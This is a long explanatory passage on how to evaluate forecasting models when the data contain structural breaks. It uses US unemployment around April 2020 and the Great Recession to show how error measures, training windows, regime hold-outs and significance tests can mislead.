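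In April 2020, unemployment jumped from 4.4% to 14.8%, so the random-walk forecast missed by 10.4 points. That month's share of the total squared error is

10.4² / (185 × 0.824²) = 108.2 / 125.6 = 0.86

One month out of 185 therefore supplies about 86% of the total. Without it, the RMSE would be 0.31.

The spread in error between test folds is just as sensitive to April 2020. Suppose the 185 months form five equal test folds and the squared error from all other months is divided evenly among them. The fold containing April 2020 then has an RMSE of 1.74 and the other four have 0.31, whether the folds are random or contiguous.

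Cross-validation on the earlier data selected linear models at all four horizons (1, 3, 6 and 12 months). On the test data, their RMSE was 9% to 35% higher than that of the random walk. This may be partly because the training data ended just after the Great Recession, when unemployment had risen steadily for almost two years. Extending a recent rise works well in such a period, but in May 2020 unemployment started to fall.

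Tree ensembles did better than the random walk at horizons of 3 to 12 months, by as much as 19% for gradient boosting at 12 months. Part of this gain may be accidental, because trees can't predict values outside their training range, and the highest unemployment rate in the training data was just under 11%. In April 2020, the random walk predicted that unemployment would still be 14.8% a year later, but it was about 6%. The trees would have had a smaller error because they couldn't predict a rate above 11%.

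The gain at 12 months was not statistically significant once Gogas allowed for the ten models compared (p = 0.12). This allowance matters because when Gogas simulated random walks, which no model can forecast better than the benchmark, the best of ten models still beat the benchmark on the test data in 32% of cases. However, the test can easily miss a real improvement. In simulations with a strong predictable signal and 60 test months, it detected the signal only 43% of the time. The selected linear models' losses weren't significant either, so the 15 years of test data provide little evidence about which model is best.

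### What each error measure hides

Changing the error measure can reduce the influence of April 2020, but it can also change which forecaster looks better. The table compares two invented forecasters over the same 185 months.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error in each of 184 months | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Absolute error in April 2020 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| RMSE | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.25 | 0.21 |
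| RMSE without April 2020 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Forecaster A has a lower RMSE than B, even though A's error is a third larger in 184 of the 185 months, because April 2020 makes up 96% of B's squared error. That month makes up only 27% of B's absolute error, so B has the lower mean absolute error.

Absolute error also favours forecasts of the median of the possible outcomes, while squared error favours forecasts of the mean, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* explains. Suppose that each month unemployment has a 1-in-185 chance of jumping by 10.4 points and otherwise stays the same. The best forecast is then the latest value plus 0.056 points under squared error, but just the latest value under absolute error, so a forecaster scored on absolute error gains nothing by allowing for a rare crisis.

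An average error that excludes the crisis months describes ordinary performance well but doesn't show how the model did when an accurate forecast might have mattered most. Analysts can also disagree about which months to exclude. The recession officially ended in April 2020, but unemployment fell rapidly for months afterwards, so excluding only the recession leaves those large changes in the average. An analyst who decides after seeing the errors can also exclude whichever months make a preferred model look better. Reporting the RMSE with and without April 2020 (0.82 and 0.31 for the random walk) shows how much that month affects the result.

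Scaled errors depend on the training period as well as the test period. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a model's mean absolute error on the test data by that of a naive forecast on the training data. A value below 1 means the model's average test error was smaller than the naive forecast's average training error. A crisis raises the MASE if it falls in the test data and lowers it if it falls in the training data.

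Suppose unemployment moves up or down by 0.15 points in each of 100 training months. A model that later misses by 0.15 points each month has a MASE of 1. If the training data also include the pandemic jump of 10.4 points, the naive forecast's average error rises to 0.25 and the model's MASE falls to 0.60, although its forecasts are no better. With the squared version of the measure, the score would fall from 1 to 0.14. This doesn't change the ranking of models tested on the same series with the same training period, but it can mislead anyone who compares scores from before and after the pandemic.

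Another approach divides each error by the benchmark's error in the same month. Forecaster B, which misses by as much as the random walk in April 2020, then scores 1 for that month, which hides how large the error was. The ratio is also undefined whenever unemployment doesn't change, because the random walk's error is then zero.

Interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast interval, does not measure the size of a miss. In Gogas's example, 88.1% of outcomes fell inside the selected model's 90% intervals at the one-month horizon. This looks close to the target because even an enormous miss in April 2020 would lower coverage by only about half a percentage point.

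### A break in the training data

After a break, an analyst has to decide how much pre-break data to keep. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some can improve forecasts. Pre-break data add bias but can reduce the variance of the estimates, as in Schnaubelt's formula.

A forecast that averages past observations shows the trade-off. Suppose the mean shifts by d after the first 10 of 20 observations, and the noise variance is 1 throughout. The average of all 20 has a bias of d/2, because half the data have the old mean, and a variance of 1/20. Its excess error, meaning the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise, is therefore d²/4 + 0.05. The average of only the 10 recent observations has no bias and a variance of 1/10, so its excess error is 0.10.

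| Shift d | All 20 observations | Last 10 only | Best weighting of the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0725 | 0.10 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.092 |

Old data help at d = 0.3 and hurt at d = 1. The two choices are equally good at d = 0.45, which is also the standard error of the estimated shift. In the last column, the old average gets only as much weight as its accuracy justifies, which is 34% at d = 0.3 and 8% at d = 1. Even after the larger shift, giving the old data some weight is slightly better than ignoring them, but an analyst would have to know d to find the best weight.

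Pesaran and Timmermann show that old data are more useful when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since, or when the noise variance rose at the break. In the example, if the old noise variance was 0.25, keeping all the data helps for shifts of up to 0.52. If it was 4, the old observations are so noisy that including them with equal weight hurts even when there is no shift (d = 0). Data from the calm Great Moderation could therefore still be useful in the more volatile conditions of 2008, if the relationships being estimated had not changed much.

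Pesaran and Timmermann's formal results assume that the model's inputs are independent of the shocks, which rules out autoregressions. They also assume that no new break occurs at the forecast date. In practice, forecasters usually don't know the size or date of the last break. For large, clear breaks, Pesaran and Timmermann suggest testing several training windows on recent data and choosing the best. For small breaks, averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths is likely to work better.

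Many breaks are too small to be worth modelling. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?*, which summarises research with Tom Boot, reports that modelling a break improves forecasts only if its standardised size exceeds one standard deviation, or about three standard deviations if the break comes early in the sample. In ten-year windows of 130 US economic series, a standard test for changing parameters found far more breaks than a test for breaks that matter for forecasting.

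Old data also make held-out error depend on how recently the break happened. Suppose a shift of d = 1 occurs after 10 observations, and an analyst keeps all the data from before and after it. The excess error is 0.92 with one new observation, 0.30 with 10 and 0.02 with 90. A test just after the break therefore gives a much worse result than a later one, even though the process and the method stay the same between the two tests.

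### How far back the break lies

Forecasting methods differ in how much of the past they use, so the same break can affect them very differently. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated monthly series of 144 observations. It forecasts the last 18 months of each series twice, once without a break and once with a single level shift of three times the series' typical standard deviation. The two versions are identical up to the break, so the difference in error comes from the break alone.

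The experiment tested three methods on five sets of 300 series. Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month of the last observed year. AutoETS fits an exponential smoothing model to the whole history. NHITS is a neural network that makes each forecast from the latest 18 observations. The table shows how much the break added to each method's MASE. Sprangers and colleagues scaled the errors for both versions by the series without the break, which avoids distorting the denominator as described above.

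| Position of the break | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASE without a break | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 72 months before the forecast date | +0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 36 months before | +0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 18 months before | +0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
| 6 months after | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 |

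The number of forecasts that copy a value from before the break explains the Seasonal Naive results. If the break came six months before the forecast date, half of the last observed year is still at the old level, and 12 of the 18 forecasts copy from that half. If it came one month before, 17 of the 18 copy an old value. The added errors in the two cases, 1.14 and 1.62, are almost exactly proportional to these counts. Once the break is more than a year old, the method copies only new values and the added error is zero.

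Old breaks slightly but persistently increase AutoETS's error, but it adapts to a recent break much faster than the other two methods. Breaks 36 or more months back barely affect NHITS, but it forecasts poorly when its 18-month window covers the levels before and after a break. Its result for a break exactly 18 months back is too noisy to interpret. A break after the forecast date increases error about equally for all three methods because none of them can predict it.

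These differences change the ranking. NHITS is the most accurate method when there is no break or the break is 36 months old, with AutoETS second. When the break is six months old, AutoETS has a total MASE of 0.96 and both other methods exceed 2. An analyst who tests from a single forecast date could choose a different method depending on how recently the last break happened. However, the experiment covers only permanent level shifts in simulated data, and both recessions were more complicated.

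### Learning from earlier recessions

When the training and test data both contain recessions, the earlier recessions may be the most useful part of the record. Artemova, Blasques and colleagues (2025), in *On the use of flexible rolling-window estimation and forecasting*, fit autoregressive models that give some past observations more weight than others. They choose the weights that give the best forecasts on a later stretch of data, then test the model on a third stretch.

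The Great Recession test used forecasts of monthly growth in US industrial production from January 2008 to June 2009. Each expansion month in the training data had weight ρ, and each recession month had weight 1 − ρ. The value of ρ was chosen using data from 2000 to 2007. In one case it was 0.083, so a recession month counted 11 times as much as an expansion month.

The effect of weighting depended on the amount of training data. With 50 years of data, including 85 recession months, weighting reduced the RMSE by 6% to 20% compared with an equally weighted fit. The reduction was statistically significant in all eight combinations of model and horizon. With 25 years, including 33 recession months, weighting increased the RMSE in five of the eight combinations, and only one of the three reductions was significant.

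Pesaran and Timmermann's trade-off can explain the difference. Concentrating on recessions reduces bias but leaves less data. A common measure of the effective number of observations is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 50 years of data and recession months counting 11 times as much as other months, the effective number is about 195. In one of the 25-year fits, ρ was 0.006, which reduces it to about 36, slightly more than the number of recession months. Artemova and colleagues also found that such extreme weights led to poor forecasts.

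The method helped more with unemployment, reducing the RMSE by 31% to 39% over the same 18 months. But all these tests cover a single recession, and they apply recession weights to a period now known to have been a recession, while a forecaster in early 2008 couldn't be sure of that. The right weights depend on the period being forecast. When Artemova and colleagues forecast the expansion of 2002 to 2007, the procedure gave recession months no weight, and the RMSE fell by only 2% to 3%.

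For the pandemic, weights that decline steadily with an observation's age gave a 24% lower RMSE than equal weights for a daily index of economic policy uncertainty based on newspaper articles. For a weekly index of economic activity, the RMSE was only 2% lower, which was not significant. Policy uncertainty rose in March 2020 and stayed high, so giving older data less weight helped. Economic activity collapsed and then quickly began to recover, so a model that had adapted to the collapse soon had to adapt again.

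For policy uncertainty, a simpler method, a single sliding window with its length chosen on earlier data, had almost the same RMSE as the declining weights. The pandemic result therefore supports using recent data after a lasting shift, but it is not evidence that elaborate weights are necessary.

### A slow recession and an abrupt one

How much a crisis adds to held-out error depends partly on its speed. From December 2007, unemployment took 22 months to rise from 5% to 10%, or about 0.23 percentage points a month. If the rise had been steady, one-month-ahead random-walk forecasts would have had a total squared error of about 1.1. The jump in April 2020 added 108 in a single month. In a test covering both crises, the Great Recession would barely affect the one-month RMSE.

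The Great Recession adds much more error at longer horizons. During the same steady rise, a 12-month-ahead random-walk forecast would eventually be 2.7 points too low every month. Its total squared error up to the peak would be about 108, the same as April 2020 produced at a one-month horizon. The pandemic's contribution also grows with the horizon, because unemployment remained high for months after the jump. A one-year forecast made before the pandemic could be far too low, and one that repeated the April 2020 value was far too high.

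The crises also differed in how much warning they gave. *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* (2023) tests models that estimate the probability of a recession from economic and financial data. Using only the data available at the time, the models largely predicted the Great Recession but could not predict the COVID-19 recession at all. The most useful predictor of the Great Recession was the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The Great Recession began in the financial system and resembled earlier recessions linked to high inflation and tight monetary policy, whereas the pandemic came from outside the economy. A model's failure to predict the COVID-19 recession is therefore weak evidence that it would miss the next financial recession.

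Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, compare GDP forecasts for the two crises from the same set of models. For both, they estimate growth in the current quarter once all three months of industrial production data are available, and then forecast later quarters. GDP shrank at an annualised rate of 2.2% in the third quarter of 2008, and several models predicted a larger fall. They then underestimated the decline in the following quarter and forecast too fast a recovery.

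In the first quarter of 2020, most of the models estimated a GDP decline of about 1.5%, while the first official figure was a decline of 4.8%. The shutdown affected only the last month of the quarter. Industrial production fell by 5.6% in March, after changes of less than half a percent in January and February. Employment fell by just 0.5% in March, and no model that used employment as its predictor estimated a decline in GDP. GDP then fell by 9% in the second quarter, compared with a maximum quarterly fall of about 2% in the Great Recession.

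Foroni and colleagues then tried to correct the 2020 forecasts by the size of the errors the models had made in 2008 and during the recovery that followed. This brought the estimates for the first quarter of 2020 closer to the official figure. But it also made the predicted recovery much slower, because the models had been too optimistic about the recovery from the financial crisis. The slower path was misleading, since almost all the uncorrected forecasts based on industrial production had GDP returning to its pre-pandemic level during 2021, and it did so in the first half of that year.

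## How is a blocked test across regimes built and read?

To build a regime hold-out, which tests a model on a regime kept out of training, an analyst has to:

1. Choose block edges from dated events, from a statistical break test, or from both.
2. Check that the distribution is roughly constant inside each block.
3. Decide whether to train only on earlier regimes or on all the others.
4. Leave a gap between the training and test data.
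5. Scale the inputs and tune the model using the training blocks alone.
6. Decide whether to freeze the model at the start of the test block or refit it as new data arrive.
7. Record the error in each test block next to that of a simple benchmark.

It is best to settle the first six before looking at any test errors, so that the results can't influence the choices.

### Choosing the edges

Dated events are easy to explain and don't depend on the series under test, but the series may change before or after the event, or not at all. A break test looks for changes in the series itself. For each possible number of breaks, the Bai–Perron method finds the dates that minimise the sum of squared residuals. It then picks the number of breaks with a sequence of tests or with an information criterion, which penalises each extra break. A newer algorithm, PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), builds the penalty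 in and minimises

Σⱼ C(segment j) + βm

where C measures how much the values within a segment differ from one another, m is the number of breaks, and β is the penalty for each one. The analyst sets β, and a lower value produces more breaks, so even edges from a break test involve some judgement.

Known events and statistical tests can disagree about where breaks occur. Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied Singapore's quarterly GDP growth from 1990 to mid-2023. The Bai–Perron method found no breaks. The Bayesian information criterion, for which lower is better, was 279.0 without a break and 281.4 with one. Attolico imposed breaks anyway, at dates including 1997 Q3, 2001 Q1, 2003 Q1, 2008 Q3, 2020 Q1 and 2022 Q1, arguing that shocks to a small, open economy can be real but reverse too quickly for the test to detect. This is plausible, and the two scores are close. But a shock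 that reverses quickly is not a lasting change, and the same argument could support almost any date. The 2001 Q1 break also comes two quarters before the event given for that year, the September 11 attacks.

Agyekum (2026), in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, divided Canadian inflation and unemployment data from 2012 to April 2026 into regimes based on known events, then compared the boundaries with statistical tests for breaks. There are four regimes: the years before the pandemic, the shock of March to December 2020, the inflation surge from January 2021 to June 2023, and the disinflation since. The PELT test found breaks in inflation at February 2021 and January 2024, and in unemployment at May 2017 and January 2024. Only the February 2021 break is close to a regime boundary, so the boundaries at the start of the pandemic and the start of the disinflation rest on events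 alone. The CUSUM test, which checks whether the errors of a simple autoregression accumulate in one direction, detected no instability in either series, though Agyekum notes that it can easily miss short spikes.

The date of a break is also uncertain. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018) describes earlier work on US GDP growth in which most tests detected a break, but the confidence interval for its date left out the slowdown of the 1970s. The paper re-estimates its own break date on a shorter sample to see whether the date moves. An analyst can check a blocked test similarly by shifting each block edge a few months in both directions and rerunning the test. If the result depends on the exact edge, it is safer to drop the months around that edge from both training and test data.

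All such edges are drawn with hindsight. *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* lists the turning points of US recessions since 1980, which the NBER announced between 4 and 21 months after they happened. It announced the start of the Great Recession in December 2008 and the end in September 2010. Grouping finished forecasts by regime gives the model no extra information, but choosing its training data by regime, or using the regime as its target, can give it information that no forecaster had at the time. The models in that paper therefore train each month on the labels available then, so for 15 months after the Great Recession ended, the labels still marked a recession. A mechanical rule can shorten the delay. One based on employment, production, income and sales identified both the start and the end of the Great Recession only six months after they happened.

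The labels must also vary within the test period. In *FinRegimeBench* (2026), which compares methods for identifying market regimes, the NBER recession label has the same value throughout the evaluation period, so that label can't show whether a method distinguishes recessions from expansions.

### Keeping blocks uniform but long enough

To check a block, an analyst can compare the mean, variance and autocorrelation of its first and second halves, or run a break test inside it. Finding no difference in a short block is only weak evidence that it is stable. If the check does find a difference, the analyst can split the block, but each part will have less data. For example, PELT detects a break in January 2024, inside Agyekum's disinflation regime. Splitting the regime there would leave only six months before the break.

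Attolico's imposed breaks produce segments ranging from eight quarters (2001–2002 and 2020–2021) to 46 (2008 Q3 to 2019 Q4). Attolico uses these segments to build prediction intervals, not to estimate error. The procedure cuts each segment into one-year blocks, so seasonal patterns stay intact and no block crosses a break. It draws blocks at random with replacement until the segment is back to its original length, then joins the segments, refits the model and makes a new forecast. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the forecasts form the interval.

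Resampling can't make up for a short regime. If the one-year blocks don't overlap, an eight-quarter segment contains only two of them, so half of all resamples use one year twice and omit the other. Another reason the intervals are likely to be too narrow is that they include the variation from refitting the model but not the unpredictable shock that separates even a perfect model's forecast from the outcome.

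### Training data, gaps and scaling

Training only on earlier regimes shows how a model would have performed at the time. Training on all the other regimes, including later ones, shows whether the relationships it learns hold in the regime left out. With three regimes, the first approach gives two tests, because the first regime has no earlier data to train on, and the second gives three. An analyst who trains on later regimes shouldn't present the result as a forecasting record. The result may also overstate how well the relationships hold in the regime left out, since the years after a crisis can contain its lasting effects.

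When the training window grows to include all past data, later test regimes get more training data than earlier ones. A model may then appear to forecast the third regime better than the second only because it was trained on more observations. Using the same number of training observations for every fit removes this difference.

If all the training data come before the test block, the gap only needs to cover the forecast horizon, as in a rolling evaluation. Training data from after the block require a wider gap. For example, Agyekum's inflation rate is the change in prices over 12 months. Two rates k months apart share 12 − k monthly price changes, so the analyst has to drop the 11 months after the test block to keep the targets from overlapping, and more if the inputs are lagged. Holding out March to December 2020 would therefore also remove the first 11 months of the 30-month inflation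 surge from the training data.

Revised data are another source of temporal leakage. *Macroeconomic Predictions Using Payments Data and Machine Learning* (Chapman and Desai, 2022) estimated Canadian GDP growth from records of electronic and paper payments. For estimates made just after the end of each month, the model's RMSE was 2.61 percentage points with the latest revised GDP figures and 2.92 with the first releases. A test of how a forecaster would have done at the time should use the figures available then.

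The same rule applies to scaling, because standardising an input with its mean over the whole series leaks information about the test regime's level into the training data. Attolico avoids this by recalculating each input's mean and standard deviation from the training data at every step. However, Attolico had already discarded inputs that failed a stationarity test, apparently run on the full series. Agyekum also seems to have used all 172 months, including the test period, to choose lag orders for ARIMA and vector autoregression (VAR), two standard models built on lagged values. The effect of either choice may be small, but a strict hold-out would repeat the stationarity test and the lag selection within each training set.

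### Tuning for a crisis that the validation data may not contain

Settings tuned on a calm recent period can fail in a crisis, as the US macroeconomic forecasts suggested. Attolico validates on the latest 12 quarters, so the settings for the first quarter of 2020 came from 2017 to 2019. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) also validates on 2017 to 2019 for its daily share and currency series, and tests from 2020 onward.

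One solution is to make the blocks long enough to contain a crisis. *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* tunes its models on 24-year blocks, training on the first 12 years and validating on the last 12. Before 2007, the longest stretch from the start of one recession to the end of the next was about 12 years, so each half should contain recession data, while smaller blocks might have contained none.

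Each block starts one year after the last. With data from February 1967, this gives about 16 blocks by late 2006, but neighbouring blocks share 23 of their 24 years. The 16 validation halves cover only four recessions between them (1980, 1981–82, 1990–91 and 2001). The overlap makes fuller use of these recessions, but the 16 scores are far from independent. Few series are long enough for this design.

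Chapman and Desai's data began only in March 2005. Their test period, 2019 and 2020, included the pandemic, and they wanted the validation data to include some of the 2008 crisis. They drew 24 months at random from October 2008 to December 2018 and predicted each one with a model trained only on earlier months. They repeated this with five different draws and chose the settings with the lowest average error.

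A random draw will probably include crisis months, but it may not. If the crisis lasted from October 2008 to June 2009, it covers nine of the 123 available months. A draw of 24 then contains 1.8 crisis months on average, and about 13% of draws contain none. The crisis months also come first, so the models that predict them have the least training data, with only 43 months for October 2008. The chosen settings may therefore partly reflect what works with little data.

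Chapman and Desai report that validation RMSE was 10–15% lower than with an ordinary growing window. This is weak evidence for the method, because the two approaches use different validation months, and one set may have been easier to predict. A better comparison would tune the same model both ways and measure its error on the same test period.

When the training data contain several regimes, an analyst can also tune by holding out each regime in turn. With regimes 1 and 2, for example, the analyst fits on regime 1 and validates on regime 2, then does the reverse. As in the final test, the model is evaluated on a regime it was not fitted on, but each fit uses less data.

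### Frozen or refitted

Even if a model isn't updated after a break, its forecasts can still adjust as its inputs change. In the earlier AR(1) example, the forecasts fall short by only half the rise in the mean, because the lagged input has already risen. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes shifts that affect a forecaster through the data used to fit it, through the recent values given to a fixed model, and through updates after the shift. It tests these separately, so that a frozen model isn't compared directly with one that has learned from the new regime.

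A frozen model's error shows how well its training carries over to the new regime. A refitted model's error also depends on how quickly it learns from new data. In the 200-observation example, refitting reduced the regression tree's average error in the new regime from 17.0 to 1.2. The refitted model's average error also falls as the test block gets longer, because the poor forecasts just after the break count for less. Reporting the error by time since the break avoids this problem.

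*Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (Hopp, 2022) compares 12 methods of nowcasting, which means estimating a current value, here quarterly US GDP growth, before the official figure appears. Nine methods stayed fixed throughout each test period, but the software for the other three, all autoregressive, re-estimated them on newer data. Hopp expects this to give the three a minimal advantage because the training sets span decades. That argument is more convincing for 2005 than for 2020, when a single quarter was extreme enough to move a model's coefficients, so it is unclear how much of the refitted models' performance during the pandemic came from the extra data.

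Refitting can also make forecasts worse if the new data are wrong. *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* tests this by pausing updates between the announcements that a recession has begun and that it has ended. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of recession months and the share of other months that the model classifies correctly. For a ridge logistic regression forecasting one month ahead, balanced accuracy was 0.894 with or without the pause. Three months ahead, the pause raised it from 0.853 to 0.881. The test period has only 20 recession months, so classifying one more of them correctly adds 0.025, almost all of the 0.028 gain.

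### Reading the results as a matrix

With several regimes, the results form a matrix with a row for each training regime and a column for each test regime. The numbers below are invented mean absolute errors for one frozen model. The benchmark repeats the last observed value.

| Trained on | Tested on regime 1 (200 months) | Tested on regime 2 (40 months) | Tested on regime 3 (160 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
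| Regime 1 | 0.70 | 2.60 | 0.75 |
| Regime 2 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.15 |
| Regime 3 | 0.72 | 2.50 | 0.68 |
| Benchmark | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The diagonal cells give the error within each regime. They need a split inside the regime, such as blocked cross-validation, because otherwise they would show training error. The other cells measure transfer between regimes. Those above the diagonal come from training on an earlier regime and testing on a later one, as a forecaster would, and those below it come from the reverse.

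Suppose an analyst trains the model on regime 1 and reports its average error over the next 200 months. The model's error is (40 × 2.60 + 160 × 0.75)/200 = 1.12, and the benchmark's is (40 × 2.00 + 160 × 1.00)/200 = 1.20. The model's error is 7% lower than the benchmark's overall, but 30% higher in regime 2.

Cells within a column share the same test months, so comparing them helps explain the failure. In the diagonal cell, where the model trains and tests on regime 2, its error is 1.60 against the benchmark's 2.00, so the regime is not too hard for it. Training on regime 1 instead raises the error by 1.00, to 2.60. If the diagonal cell had also been around 2.60, transfer would not have been the problem.

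Comparing cells within a row is less informative because some regimes are harder to predict than others. Comparing each cell with the benchmark row partly corrects for this. It is also safer than relying on R², which can be strongly negative in a short, calm block even when the errors are small, as the icebreaker study showed.

The model in the regime 2 row had only 40 months of training data, which may explain its poor results on the other regimes. To check, the analyst could train on 40 months of regime 1 and test on regime 3. If the error rises from 0.75 to around 1.15, a shortage of data is enough to explain the result.

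Too little data can even make the diagonal worse than the other cells. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026) gives an example with regions in place of periods. It forecasts a European panel of investment data with an AR(1) and estimates the coefficient from either European or US data. The US coefficient gave better forecasts in seven of eight test years, raising R² by 0.037 on average. The European panel was smaller, and its estimated coefficient ranged from 0.02 to 0.34 across the test years, while the US coefficient stayed between 0.34 and 0.48.

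An average across regimes can hide a failure in one of them. In *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession*, the ridge model forecasting one month ahead identified 85% of the recession months between November 2006 and October 2021. It identified 17 of the 18 months in the Great Recession but neither of the two in the COVID-19 recession.

### Five applied designs

Several of these studies use blocks or regimes, but for different purposes.

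| Study | Use of blocks or regimes | Final test | Model during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopp | Three separate test periods | 1972–1983, 2005–2010, 2016–2021 | Nine methods frozen, three refitted |
| *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* | Overlapping 24-year blocks for tuning | November 2006 to October 2021 | Refitted monthly |
| Chapman and Desai | Random validation months that may include a crisis | January 2019 to December 2020 | Growing window |
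| Attolico | Resampling within segments for prediction intervals | 2017 Q1 to 2023 Q2 | Refitted quarterly |
| Agyekum | Grouping errors by dated regime | From September 2020 | Tree models refitted monthly, neural networks every three months |

All five train on the past in their final test, so none fills in a whole matrix. Hopp's design is the closest to a regime hold-out, because most of its models learn nothing from the test period. The next table shows the RMSE of some methods divided by that of an ARMA model, which predicts GDP growth from its own past values and past errors. Hopp made each estimate at five dates, from two months before the end of the quarter to two months after, and the figures are averages over those dates.

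| Method | 1972–1983 | 2005–2010 | 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM neural network | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Simple neural network | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The LSTM and the Bayesian VAR, which predicts several series from one another's past values, did well in every period, but other methods changed rank. The dynamic factor model, which summarises many series with a few common factors, ranked second of the 12 methods in the first period, then sixth and fifth. The simple neural network rose from eleventh to fifth and then fourth. An analyst with data from only the first period would therefore have chosen the factor model over the simple network, even though the network ranked higher in both later periods.

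A model's results may differ between test periods partly because its inputs differ. Many data series start too late to be used in the first test period, so the later models had more inputs. The factor model did better in both later periods when Hopp gave it only the inputs from the first.

The ARMA benchmark forecast poorly during the pandemic, which makes every other method look better in the last column. After GDP collapsed in the second quarter of 2020, the ARMA model predicted another large fall for the third, when growth was the highest on record. The low ratios therefore don't mean that the other methods were more accurate during the pandemic.

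The last period also combines two regimes, since 16 of its 23 quarters came before 2020. Splitting it at the start of 2020 would have shown that the ARMA model, the simplest of the 12 methods, was the most accurate over the first 16 quarters and did very badly over the other seven.

Chapman and Desai did separate the two stretches. Their payments-data model had a lower RMSE for GDP growth than a linear benchmark, by 16% between January 2019 and February 2020 and by 34% from March to December 2020. Part of the larger gain may again reflect the benchmark's poor forecasts during the pandemic. The model for the second stretch also had 14 more months of training data, up to February 2020.

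Agyekum reports the error in each regime of six models that forecast inflation, with unemployment as one of the inputs. One month ahead, ARIMA had the lowest RMSE in every regime with enough data. During the inflation surge its RMSE was 0.58 percentage points, compared with 1.48 for a random forest. In the disinflation the gap was much smaller, at 0.36 against 0.49. The gap was probably wider in the surge because inflation rose to 8.1% after years near the 2% target, which took it outside the range of the forest's training data.

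These figures don't measure transfer to an unseen regime. Testing began in September 2020, so there are no results for the years before the pandemic. There are at most four months of results for the pandemic shock, and the models had already trained on its first six months. As the surge went on, the models also trained on its earlier months.

Tree models had the lowest errors at six and twelve months ahead, in both the surge and the disinflation. XGBoost's overall RMSE was 0.92 at one month, 1.29 at six and 0.94 at twelve. The twelve-month result needs caution, because it is surprising that a tree model could predict such a surge about as well a year ahead as a month ahead. One possible explanation is that the test months differed, with 45 for the twelve-month horizon and 57 for the others. Another is that there was no gap between the training and test data, which would have let the model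 train on inflation rates from after the forecast date.

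## How much can a few regimes prove?

A regime test can produce hundreds of forecast errors from only two or three regimes. These errors may be good evidence of how a model performed within each regime, but they are much weaker evidence of how it will perform in a new one.

Suppose an analyst compares a model with a benchmark over three consecutive regimes of 100 months each. The monthly loss difference is the model's squared error minus the benchmark's, so it is negative when the model is more accurate. Its average is −0.6 in the first regime, −0.3 in the second and +0.3 in the third. Within each regime, it varies independently from month to month with a standard deviation of 1, so each average has a standard error of 0.1. The model clearly won in the first two regimes and lost in the third.

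The average over all three regimes is −0.2. The analyst has to treat the three regime averages as three observations to judge whether the model would forecast better in regimes like these. Their standard deviation is 0.46, which gives a standard error of about 0.265 (0.46/√3). The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.3 to +0.9, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for either forecaster. Ten times as many months in each regime would reduce the standard error only to about 0.259.

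Adding more series may not help much either. Unemployment data from 50 countries contain 50 records of 2020, but only one pandemic.

Counting wins shows the same problem. If each regime is a coin toss, a worthless model beats the benchmark in three regimes out of three with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8. Getting that probability below 5% takes five wins out of five. If an analyst tries ten worthless models whose results are independent, the probability that at least one wins all three regimes is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74%. Three wins out of three are also compatible with a model that wins in only 37% of regimes, since 0.37³ is about 5%. The count ignores the size of each win, but three regimes give little information about how much that size varies.

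### The Diebold–Mariano test

Forecasters usually compare two sets of errors with the Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995. Its statistic is the mean loss difference divided by its long-run standard error:

t = d̄ / (σ̂/√T)

Here d̄ is the mean loss difference over T forecasts. The long-run variance σ̂² is the ordinary variance plus twice the sum of the covariances between loss differences at nearby dates. If the loss differences follow an AR(1) with ρ = 0.5, the long-run variance is three times the ordinary one, so using the ordinary variance would overstate t by a factor of 1.7. In a large sample, a t value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

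The null hypothesis is that the two forecasters have the same expected loss at every date. The test assumes that loss differences become less dependent as they get further apart in time, that extreme values are not too common, and that the sample is long enough for the mean loss difference to be roughly normally distributed. The test works best when one forecaster is better by a constant amount.

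*Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) uses a common rule based on T^(2/9) to choose how many covariances to include. With 300 months of data, this rule includes only covariances between months one or two apart, but a regime can last for years.

In the three-regime example, this rule gives a t-statistic of about −2.9, which is strongly significant. Treating the three regime averages as the observations gives −0.76, which is far from significant. The first result concerns average accuracy over these 300 months, while the second concerns regimes in general. A significant Diebold–Mariano result therefore doesn't show that the model will be more accurate than its competitor in the next regime.

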